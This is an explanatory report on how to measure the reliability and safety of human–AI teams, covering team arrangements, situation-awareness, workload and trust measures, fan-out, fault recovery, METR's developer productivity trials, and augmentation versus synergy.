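# Measuring the Reliability and Safety of Human–AI Teams

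## What is a human–AI team, and what would it take to assure one?

A human–AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose combined work produces an outcome. A doctor who consults an AI's reading of a scan before writing a diagnosis is part of one, as are a programmer who checks code from an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) and the staff of a hospital ward who share one AI system. Anyone responsible for such a team will want to know how often it gets things right and how bad its mistakes are. Testing the AI and the person separately and combining the results can't reliably show this, because people work differently once they see an AI's answer. Some defer to it, some ignore it, and many do a bit of both depending on the case.

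So a test has to cover the joint system, which consists of the people, the AI, the interface between them and the working procedure. Engineers have long counted people as parts of a system. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the international standard vocabulary for this kind of work, includes humans and operator instructions among the possible elements of a system, along with hardware and software. If a hospital keeps the same doctor and the same AI but changes the rule about who gives an opinion first, it has a new joint system and may need to test it again.

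Researchers disagree about whether "team" is the right word. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) reserves it for people and machines that pursue the same goal, affect the situation and coordinate their actions. It counts a machine that only carries out direct instructions as a tool. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the word altogether, because it may lead users to expect more of the software than it can deliver. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field with the US military in mind, considers this objection but keeps the word. It concedes that AI systems of the time fell well short of being good teammates, but considers it useful to describe what a good one would do. The distinction matters little for measurement, because a doctor who trusts a bad recommendation harms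 the patient whether the software was a teammate or a tool. A broad sense of "team" that covers both is therefore more useful.

### Four arrangements

Much more depends on who does what. In the simplest arrangement, the AI suggests an answer and a person decides. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of endoscopists who judged videos of lesions with and without AI support. Because an endoscopist can do the whole task alone, it is fairly easy to measure what the AI adds.

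A person reviewing finished AI work rarely does the task from scratch, so the relevant measures are the share of the AI's mistakes they catch and the share of its good work they wrongly reject. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had people judge, among other things, whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Panels of three raters working without AI help correctly identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans and would have let the other 10.3% through.

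A person may also supervise several machines at once, setting their goals, watching for trouble and stepping in when needed. Engineers have called this supervisory control since at least the 1970s. Because attention is limited, an operator who would notice any single drone drifting off course may miss one when two drift at the same moment. An error rate from a trial with one drone is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on a shift with five.

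Finally, several people may work together with an AI. Shi, Wang and colleagues give the example of a simulation in which four-person intensive care teams of physicians and nurses worked with an AI agent. The result depends partly on what the people tell each other, for instance whether a nurse speaks up when the AI's suggestion looks wrong.

Researchers use the same vocabulary for different human–AI arrangements. Shi, Wang and colleagues read 86 papers in full and found 27 about one person with an AI and 23 about groups of peers. Fourteen of the 27 single-person papers described their outcomes in team terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination", so a reader cannot infer the arrangement from the label. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, which is a serious gap for groups, since a nurse cannot challenge a recommendation she did not see. Shi, Wang and colleagues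 hand-picked the papers for variety, so these counts do not show how common each arrangement is.

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) offers a finer classification. It sorts 54 experiments from 53 papers using a scheme that psychologists built for all-human teams. The experiments are grouped by how the members' work depends on each other, whether the members could swap roles, who leads and how information flows. Five combinations each appeared at least three times, and together they account for 42 of the experiments.

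| Team type | Members | How the work proceeds | Roles | Leadership | Experiments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | One person, one AI | In turn | Different | One member | 18 | AI suggests what a photograph shows; the person decides |
| Ad hoc Dependency | Three or more | All together | Different | Shared | 11 | Pilot, photographer and AI navigator photograph targets from the air |
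| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Different | One member | 6 | Person and AI fill food orders in the game *Overcooked*, each able to do only some of the steps |
| Paired Equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 | Person and AI score goals in the game *Rocket League* |
| Group Equanimity | Three or more | All together | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

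The five types do not match the four arrangements one to one. Taking advice is the AI Assistant type, and reviewing finished work would be too, because in both the AI goes first, the person goes second and the person is in charge. The scheme therefore cannot distinguish a doctor who already has an opinion from a reviewer who sees only the finished product, and that difference matters a good deal for safety. One person directing five drones fits none of the types.

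The counts are rough. Hughes sorted the papers alone, and the search caught only papers that used the phrase "human-AI team". It also stopped at April 2025, so most work on recent AI agents is missing. The main warning still holds. A lesson about sharing the lead in *Rocket League* is of little use to a pair in which the human always makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli add that anyone who wants to assure a team's safety must first define which team they mean.

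### Performing well and being safe

Suppose a hospital pharmacist and an AI check 1,000 prescriptions, ten of which would seriously harm the patient. They judge 985 correctly.

That 98.5% measures the team's performance on the cases in the trial. System reliability is the probability that the joint system does its task correctly under stated conditions of use, such as weekday shifts with a full staff. The less the trial resembles those real shifts, the less we can trust its estimate of this probability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the guidance on AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines an item as reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

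Whether the team is safe depends on which 15 prescriptions it got wrong. If it held back 15 harmless ones, some patients waited longer for their medicine. If it approved all ten dangerous ones and held back five harmless ones, its score is still 98.5%. A team that approved every prescription without reading it would score higher, at 99%.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defines safety in *Safety-III* (2026) as freedom from losses that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. She distinguishes safety from reliability with the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but is safe to fire only in the desert, away from the shooter. She concludes that safety depends on context and reliability does not. This slightly overstates the difference, since the standard definition ties reliability to given conditions, but the example does show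 that a system can do what its specification requires and still cause harm.

A human–AI team can be unsafe even when every part works. Leveson told MIT News in 2012 that accidents increasingly arise from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed. In a pharmacy, for example, the AI might correctly mark an interaction between two drugs as "moderate". The screen hides moderate warnings during busy hours, as its designers intended. The pharmacist approves what the screen shows, as the procedure requires, and the patient gets the wrong drugs.

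The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. A claim must be a true-or-false statement about a well-defined property, and it must specify limits on the property's value, the conditions under which the claim holds, how long it holds, and how much uncertainty remains. "The team is safe" does not meet these requirements. A much closer example is "On weekday shifts over the next year, this pharmacist and this AI will let through fewer than one in a hundred dangerous prescriptions."

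Supporting that claim would take a measure that counts dangerous misses separately, a trial under conditions like those of the real shifts, and far more than ten dangerous prescriptions. Even if the team had caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The claim would also need an argument connecting it to the evidence, which engineers write up as an assurance case.

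### Reliable teams and reliable measures

"Reliability" has a second meaning, which often causes confusion. Psychologists and statisticians call a measure reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it. This is measurement reliability, and a team can have high system reliability while the instrument used to measure it has low measurement reliability, or the reverse.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) shows that expert ratings can be a poor instrument. Three experts rated AI responses in mental health settings for safety and related qualities. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement and error, so a safety score from one of these experts depends partly on which expert gave it. Agreement was lowest on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. More careful rating might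 not have helped much, because the experts disagreed about what an AI should do in that setting.

Consistency is not enough either. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI marked handwritten university exams twice. The marks from its first run were slightly closer to those from its second than to the human grader's. One run was 1.18 marks more generous than the human grader, and the other was 1.37 marks more generous. Repeating the AI's marking would not have exposed this gap, which only showed up in comparison with an outside reference. Even then, the human grader might be the one who was wrong.

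A measure also needs construct validity, which means that it captures what it is meant to measure. A trust questionnaire may produce the same scores every week but measure how much people like the interface instead of how much they trust the AI.

The measures come from several fields with different practices, which is part of the trouble. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, supplied measures of workload, trust and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on). Research on human–robot interaction added measures of coordination. Wojton and colleagues imagine a drone that finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot that pulls them out and a medic who treats them, and they argue that evaluators cannot tell where such a team is fragile from the number of people rescued. Evaluators also have to look at how the three divide the work and pass it on.

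Reliability engineering contributed ways to calculate how often a whole system fails from how its parts fail. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) finds that tests of AI agents largely lack this distinction between system and component failure. Machine learning contributed accuracy on a fixed set of test cases, a component metric that describes the AI alone. It is the easiest of these metrics to collect, but it can be badly misleading. The National Academies review describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Few evaluations are both technical and human-centred. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers on AI evaluation in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation and 15% covered both.

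### One hundred cases

An invented example shows what we cannot learn from component metrics. A person and an AI separately work through the same 100 cases, each with one right answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Human wrong** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

On 100 cases, the person alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. Both are wrong on ten of the same cases, compared with about six if their errors were unrelated. When they work through the 100 cases as a team, with the AI advising and the person deciding, they get 78 right. Researchers call the improvement over the person alone augmentation, but there is no synergy because the team does worse than the AI alone.

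The team's score of 78 cannot be derived from the table. Suppose the team gets right all 60 cases that both got right alone, and gets wrong all ten that both got wrong. Its score then depends on the 30 cases where they disagree. A person who always keeps their own answer brings the team to 70, one who always follows the AI brings it to 80, and one who always picks the right side brings it to 90. Knowing that the total was 78 does not show how the team reached it. The person may have corrected four of the AI's ten correctable mistakes and accepted its help on 14 of the other 20 cases, or corrected eight and accepted help on ten. The starting assumption could also be wrong, since a confusing explanation can lead someone to abandon a right answer, and a good one can lead them to an answer that neither had found alone.

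Real data show much the same pattern. Across 3,957 items, Shi, Christ and colleagues found that panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. With Google's Gemini in place of Sonnet, the two figures were 13.2% and 14.2%, so the two tables are almost alike. When Sonnet helped the panels by listing candidate answers, they scored 61.7%, slightly worse than without help. When Gemini helped by splitting the task into smaller questions, they scored 64.5%. Both the model and the kind of help changed, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference, but neither assisted score could have been predicted from the tables.

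## What is measured about how a team works, and how are those measures validated?

The team could have scored 78 out of 100 whether the person checked each of the AI's answers or was too tired to check and accepted most of them. To find out which, or to get a warning before mistakes accumulate, an evaluator has to measure how the team works. Researchers test how well people understand the situation, ask them how hard the work feels and how much they trust the AI, record how the team communicates, and observe what happens when something breaks.

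Most of these measures are after something nobody can observe directly, and some of the most popular have surprisingly little evidence behind them.

### Situation awareness

The usual definition of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. A person perceives what is happening, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. For example, a nurse working with an AI that recommends drug doses might see that a patient's blood pressure has dropped, realise that the last dose caused it, and expect the AI's next recommendation to make it worse.

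The best-studied test of this is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The evaluator freezes a simulation at a moment the participants can't predict and asks them questions, such as what the patient's blood pressure is, whether the current dose is too high, and what will happen if nobody changes it. Experts with full knowledge of the scenario supply the correct answers. The simulation then resumes until the next freeze, and the evaluator scores each level, or each question, separately.

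*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. It suggests SAGAT as the best current practice, mainly because of its sensitivity. Sensitivity is the share of studies in which SAGAT scores differed between two conditions, such as experts and novices, when theory predicted they would. It was 85.5% across 152 studies, and 94% across the 64 that used SAGAT as intended.

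These figures are good, but they make SAGAT look slightly better than it is. "As intended" includes having enough participants, and a larger sample makes a real difference easier to detect with any instrument. The theory may also have been wrong in some of the studies, in which case a good measure should have shown no difference.

A rival technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), asks questions while the task keeps running. People can see their displays and may delay answering until they have time. Moens and colleagues report a sensitivity of only 64%. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, which suggests that the technique partly measures how busy someone is. Its discriminant validity is therefore doubtful, meaning that it may not separate its target from other things. Letting people wait makes this worse, because they can answer in quiet moments and the evaluator learns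 little about busy ones.

Reviews disagree about whether the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which freezes a simulation to question people, disrupts their work. One review found it intrusive. Another found no harm to performance in any of 11 SAGAT studies, but found harm to performance or workload in six of 15 studies of the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which asks questions without freezing the task. Work on a busy hospital ward can't be frozen, so most SAGAT evidence about teams comes from simulations. Each new task also needs its own questions, which take a lot of work to write.

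The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) takes the far easier approach of asking people after the task how aware they were. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. Moens and colleagues cite evidence that self-ratings instead reflect confidence and workload, and that people who did well may rate their awareness highly even when it was low. This is a serious weakness in a human–AI team, because a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis without noticing anything amiss will still feel well informed.

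Eye tracking doesn't require asking people questions, but it only shows where they looked. A pharmacist, for example, can look straight at a warning and not take it in. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation for at least one eye-tracking measure.

The evidence on SAGAT's measurement reliability is thin. One review of five studies found relevant evidence in two, all of it low quality. Another review reported a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha ranged from .373 to .723. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to different questions rise and fall together, and researchers usually want at least .70. A low alpha may be less of a problem here than for a personality test, because a nurse can know a patient's blood pressure without knowing what the AI will recommend next. But it does make combining her answers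 into one total risky. A better check would be to test the same nurses again in an equivalent scenario.

Predictive validity is whether a measure predicts an outcome that matters, such as performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) combined 678 estimates from 77 papers, using ten measures of situation awareness, and found an average correlation with performance of 0.26. Squaring that gives about 0.07, so differences in awareness account for roughly 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for a single estimate was wide, from −0.15 to 0.60. They conclude that improving awareness may not improve performance much. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which draws on 87 studies, describes the association somewhat more favorably, as moderate.

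An average correlation can also understate a curved relationship, because an ordinary correlation coefficient assumes a straight line. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found that performance followed a curve as awareness rose.

We should expect only a weak link between scores on SAGAT, a test of situation awareness, and how well a human–AI team performs. A nurse who has no idea what is going on will still give the right dose by following an AI that happens to be right, and one who understands everything may lack the authority to stop a wrong dose. SAGAT can help explain why a team failed, but a high score is poor evidence that the team will succeed.

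### Workload

The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire developed for aerospace in the 1970s and 1980s. People rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The evaluator combines the six ratings into one number.

The way the evaluator combines the six ratings can change the score considerably. Suppose a pharmacist rates mental demand 80 out of 100, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 (where a high number means a poor performance) and physical demand 10. The plain average, called Raw TLX, is about 48. In the original version, the pharmacist also picks, from each of the 15 pairs of dimensions, the one that contributed more to the workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times she picks it, divided by 15. If she ranks the six in the order above, the weights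 run from 5/15 for mental demand down to zero for physical demand, and the score is about 65.

The same ratings can produce a score of 48 or 65. If a rater's choices are consistent, the top dimension always gets exactly a third of the weight, even if she thinks it caused nearly all of the load.

More fundamentally, researchers don't agree on what workload is. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on human–computer interaction (HCI), cites a review that found 68 definitions and quotes an earlier paper's statement that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is". Some definitions refer to the demands of the task, others to the effort a person puts in, and others to how much capacity they have to spare. These can easily change in different ways once an AI joins the team. If the AI takes over half of the checking, the task demands less, but a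 conscientious pharmacist may use the time she saves to check the rest more carefully.

Whether a workload questionnaire measures workload is a question of construct validity. One way to investigate it is to check whether two measures of the same thing agree, which is called convergent validity. Babaei and colleagues ran an experiment with the NASA-TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which asks about demands on particular mental resources such as short-term memory. They found little evidence that the two converge, or that either is sensitive to the differences HCI researchers care about. The result doesn't show which questionnaire is at fault, and perhaps neither is, if "workload" covers several different things. Matthews and colleagues (2019) suggest that the ratings may describe how people perceive themselves, which is only loosely connected to how they process the task.

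The NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, can help detect when a system makes work harder. If everyone on a ward says the new system is exhausting, the hospital should probably listen. But a low score is hard to interpret, because an AI can make work easier by doing it well or by leading people to stop checking it. Both can lower the score, though their implications for safety are nearly opposite.

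### Trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I can count on this system", often on a scale from one to seven. The answers are easy to collect, but they don't directly show what doctors will do, which is what a hospital mostly wants to know.

In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) reviews behavioural studies and concludes that stated trust aligns only weakly with reliance. People who say they distrust an AI may still follow it when they are short of time or their employer expects them to. Others report high trust but ignore the AI on critical or ambiguous cases. Lee argues that this happens because trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do under constraints. Because the review summarises other researchers' experiments, it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular effect size.

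Even a trust scale that perfectly predicted how often people follow an AI would not show whether they follow it when it is right. In the invented example, the person and the AI disagree on 30 cases, and the AI is right on 20 of them. Suppose the scale correctly predicts that the person will follow the AI on 20 of the 30. The team scores 90 if those are the 20 on which the AI is right, but only 70 if they include all ten on which it is wrong. (Both figures assume, as before, that the team handles the other 70 cases just as the person and the AI did alone.) Researchers have separate behavioural measures for which answers people follow.

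Trust in AI teammates also tends to decline because people overestimate them at first, according to a 2024 review cited in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026). A trust rating from the first day of a trial could therefore overstate trust in the sixth month.

### Coordination and fan-out

Evaluators can measure coordination by recording who spoke to whom, how long a request went unanswered and how often the person stepped in. Some of this data is very detailed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers labelled 143 hours of programmers' screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, which let them compare how people spent their time with and without AI.

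These records are more objective than a questionnaire, but someone still has to interpret them. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) lists "intervention frequency", how often an operator interacts with the machine. If it falls, the machine may have improved, or the operator may have stopped watching. Likewise, a surgical team that barely speaks may know the routine by heart, or its junior members may be afraid to speak up. To show that a count of messages measures good coordination, researchers would need an independent judgement of how well the team coordinated, or evidence that the count predicts how the team performs later.

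Research on human–robot interaction has a more ambitious timing measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can manage. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to get it going again. The share of the operator's time that one robot takes up is its interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Damacharla and colleagues define fan-out as the inverse of that share, which gives:

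**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

If a robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4. The operator spends 30 seconds on each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as its 90 seconds run out.

This only works if the robots take turns. If all four need help at the same moment, the last one waits 90 seconds for the operator, and the formula doesn't account for that wait. A standard queueing model, which lets both times vary randomly around the same averages, gives an average wait of about 31 seconds each time a robot needs help. Each robot then spends about a fifth of its time waiting, even though the operator is idle for about a fifth of the time. The delay hardly matters for robots mowing a lawn, but an operator with a fan-out of four may not be able to manage four drones safely near buildings.

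The inputs are also unreliable. Someone who switches between robots needs time to work out what each one has been doing. If the evaluator left out ten seconds for this, the real interaction time is 40 seconds instead of 30, and fan-out drops to 3.25. Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable work. A stricter standard that cut it from 90 seconds to 60 would lower fan-out to three, even with interaction time at 30 seconds. Damacharla and colleagues found that researchers interpret the closely related term "neglect tolerance" in several ways, including the time a robot runs without intervention and the time it sits idle, so two laboratories could easily report different fan-outs for the same robots.

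### Recovery from faults

Serious faults are rare in ordinary use, so evaluators sometimes cause them on purpose. In a simulated pharmacy shift, they might make the AI mix up two patients' records, then record whether and how quickly the pharmacist notices, what she does, and when the right drugs reach the right patients. This measures safety more directly than the other process measures do, because it shows how the team responds to a fault. It also reveals problems with procedure, such as when the pharmacist spots the mix-up at once but has no way to stop the order.

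Average detection time can be misleading because it leaves out people who never notice the fault. If six of ten pharmacists taking the test notice the mix-up after an average of 20 seconds and four never notice it, the average sounds excellent even though four pharmacists would have harmed someone. The evaluator therefore has to report the share who missed the fault alongside the time.

Another difficulty is that people who know they are being tested look harder for faults, and harder still after finding one. Training can also distort the results. Lee's recommendation that users practise on collections of known AI failures seems sensible, but a test with the same failures would partly measure memory. Lee therefore proposes measuring whether the skill transfers to other cases, tasks and versions of the model.

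To validate a fault test properly, researchers would have to check whether teams that recover well in the simulator also recover well from real faults. Real faults are rare, so this could take years. Until then, a good result mostly shows that the team can handle the kinds of fault the evaluators thought of.

### Published sets of metrics

Several researchers have tried to choose a standard set from the many measures available. Damacharla and colleagues searched the literature on people working with robots and software agents, considered 188 articles, and sorted the metrics they found by whether they describe the human, the machine or the team. From these they propose a common set for benchmarking. They concede that teams are hard to compare on one scale because so much depends on the application and the number of members.

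Lee groups metrics for a person making decisions with an AI's advice under four questions: what happened, how the person used the AI, what went wrong and what changed over time. Evaluators can compute most of these metrics from logs of what people did, without asking them how they feel.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI developers put too much effort into beating people at tasks and should test how well AI works with people. Their metrics cover the team's results, the effects on the person and the fluency of the collaboration.

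| | Damacharla and colleagues | Lee | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of metrics** | Human; machine; team | Outcomes; reliance and interaction; safety and harm; learning and readiness | Team task performance; human-centric outcomes; collaborative fluency |
| **Examples** | Situation awareness, intervention frequency, fan-out | Gain over person or AI alone, harm caused by AI advice, skill on new cases | Accuracy, mental effort, sense of control, recovery from mistakes |
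| **Setting** | Mainly robots, drones and software agents | AI advice on decisions | Human–AI teams in general |
| **Status** | Proposed from a literature review | Proposed, drawing on earlier experiments | Proposed in a position paper |

The sets of metrics would classify the same event differently. Suppose a pharmacist is about to reject a dangerous prescription but approves it after seeing that the AI has approved it. Lee's metrics would count this in a separate category for harm caused by the AI. Kulveit and colleagues' scheme would count it as lower team accuracy and inappropriate reliance, but has no separate category for safety. Damacharla and colleagues include human safety, but mainly as physical risk to people who work near machines.

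Lee's approach seems the most useful of the three for safety, but it requires data that many workplaces don't have. An evaluator can tell that the pharmacist changed her mind only if she recorded her first opinion before seeing the AI's. Someone who reviews finished AI work may never form an independent first opinion, so this measure of harm would not apply.

All three sets of measures are proposals. Researchers have tested some of the individual measures, including SAGAT and the NASA-TLX, but those tests don't validate a whole set. Lee lists the paper's contributions as a taxonomy, definitions and a mapping from metrics to design, none of which is a test on data. One useful test would check whether teams that score well on Lee's "readiness" metrics later have fewer accidents.

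Kulveit and colleagues call validating proxy measures at scale the biggest challenge in adapting HCI methods to AI. Existing instruments for things like trust rely on surveys, trained observers or asking people to think aloud, none of which works for a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Developers would need signals from logs instead, and would have to show that those signals measure the right thing before training an AI to improve them. The paper treats the existing questionnaires for trust and cognitive load as validated, which seems too generous given what Babaei and colleagues found about workload.

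To keep costs down, Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation. Developers would first screen an AI by itself, then test it with stand-ins for human users, such as other AI models that imitate people, and bring in real participants as the system approaches deployment. They warn that the simulated users probably show too little bias, fatigue and emotion, and vary less than real users do. For example, a simulated pharmacist that never gets tired is a poor test of whether real pharmacists will keep checking at the end of a night shift.

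### Do results on proxy tasks carry over?

Studies with real people often use proxy tasks, which are simplified or artificial versions of the work that researchers care about. These tasks let researchers give everyone the same problem and score it the same way, but the results may not hold for the real work.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task and estimated that AI cut their time on it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. An earlier experiment found a 56% speed-up, but its task was to write a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most programming and probably resembles much of the AI's training text.

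For their own trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, job by job, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and were paid $150 an hour.

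The main measure was the percentage change in completion time:

**Change = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed − 1**

The researchers estimated this with a statistical model that used the developers' forecasts to adjust for each job's difficulty. Because everyone had defined the jobs before the random draw, a developer couldn't look more productive by splitting one job into three or writing longer code.

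The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts also wrongly predicted time savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers reported their own times, which may seem like a weakness given how wrong people can be about AI's effect. But reporting how long a job took means describing something that happened, while estimating how much time AI saved requires imagining doing the job another way, which people seem to be bad at. Most developers also recorded their screens, which let the researchers check whether they had followed the rules on AI use.

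Google's 21% time saving on an assigned task and METR's 19% slowdown on real work show that a result from one assigned task can't be assumed to match the effect on experienced people doing their own jobs. They don't show that the type of task caused the difference, because the engineers, tools and code also differed. Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming that their Google estimate applies elsewhere. METR's developers knew their projects extremely well, so the AI may have had less to add. A cleaner test would give the same people the same AI for both an artificial task and their real work.

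The trial is much stronger evidence about self-reports because the beliefs and the times came from the same people. An organisation that relied on a satisfaction survey would have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

### What happened when METR tried again

The 19% figure describes AI tools from early 2025, which have improved greatly since. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals included zero.

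METR considers these results unreliable because many developers had come to like AI so much that they didn't want to work without it. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back jobs that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial was therefore short of the people and jobs that AI probably helped most, so the true time saving was likely larger. Jobs had also become harder to time, since developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited.

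METR has tried other methods in the meantime. In a note from the same month, METR (2026) estimated from records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent that they completed the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because people use an agent most where it helps most and may use it for things that weren't worth doing before. For example, someone who builds a polished dashboard in one hour instead of ten saves nine hours only if they would otherwise have built it.

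In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers that asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. The answers were fairly consistent, and METR removed only 3% of responses for poor quality. Consistency is evidence that a measure is reliable, but people who all overestimate AI in the same way will also give consistent answers. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

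The newest study returns to an assigned task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot published on 30 November, gave participants eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task and everyone had an AI, participants couldn't hold back jobs they would hate to do without one. But since no one worked without AI, the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people working alone. It also measures progress on a single program, so whether the speed-up would carry over to the rest of a researcher's work is unknown.

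## Does the team do better than its best member?

A hospital that employs pharmacists and can buy an AI could use the pharmacists alone, the AI alone, or both together. To find the most accurate option, it has to compare the team with each member working alone, and there are two measures for doing this.

**Augmentation = team's score − human's score alone**

**Synergy = team's score − the higher of the human's score alone and the AI's score alone**

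In the invented set of 100 cases, augmentation is 78 − 70 = 8 and synergy is 78 − 80 = −2. The team does better than the person alone but slightly worse than the AI alone.

A trial of only 100 cases may not show whether the team or the AI is better. Suppose the team corrected four of the AI's mistakes and changed six of its right answers to wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for synergy would run from about −8 to +4, so either could be better.

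Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) define the two terms this way in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Across 106 experiments, they found augmentation but no synergy on average. Other researchers call synergy "complementarity", and some use "synergy" for a gain over the human alone. Readers therefore need to check a paper's baseline before concluding that a team beat its best member.

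### The ceiling of 90

A team that only chooses between its members' answers can get at most 90 of the 100 cases right, because both members got the other ten wrong. To reach 90, it would have to pick the correct answer every time they disagreed.

Discussion could in principle solve some of those ten. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) imagine a radiologist who diagnoses a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. The tumour is actually benign. The radiologist knows the patient's history, and the AI can highlight the regions of the scan that influenced its answer. Together they might reach a diagnosis that neither had proposed.

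This is harder on a yes-or-no question. If both members are wrong, they have given the same answer, so the team would have to reject an answer they both believed.

### How much of the potential does a team realise?

Hemmer and colleagues call a team's room for improvement its complementarity potential, and they measure it by counting the errors of the team's better member. They divide it into an inherent part, the errors that the weaker member would have avoided, and a collaborative part, the cases that both members got wrong. The potential exists because people and AI systems have different information or abilities. In one of their experiments, for example, people valuing houses could see a photograph that the AI could not.

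They then count how many errors the team avoids compared with its better member. In their example, an AI makes 13 errors on 25 cases and a person makes 15, with both wrong on five of the same cases. The team makes nine errors, four fewer than the AI alone, so it has achieved a reduction of four out of a possible 13, or 31%.

The same method applies to the 100 cases, where the team's score of 78 could have come about in at least two ways.

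| | Hemmer and colleagues' 25 cases | 100 cases: person corrects 4 AI errors, loses 6 right answers | 100 cases: person corrects 8 AI errors, loses 10 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inherent potential** | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| **Collaborative potential** | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| **Inherent effect** | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| **Collaborative effect** | 1 | −6 | −10 |
| **Total effect (synergy)** | 4 | −2 | −2 |

The split is useful because it distinguishes two teams with the same score. The person in the last column is much better at catching the AI's mistakes but also overrules it too often, which calls for different training. The "collaborative effect" is slightly misleading because it subtracts spoiled answers from new solutions. The 1 in the first column is three cases that neither member had solved minus two that the AI had right and the team got wrong. It would be better to report both counts.

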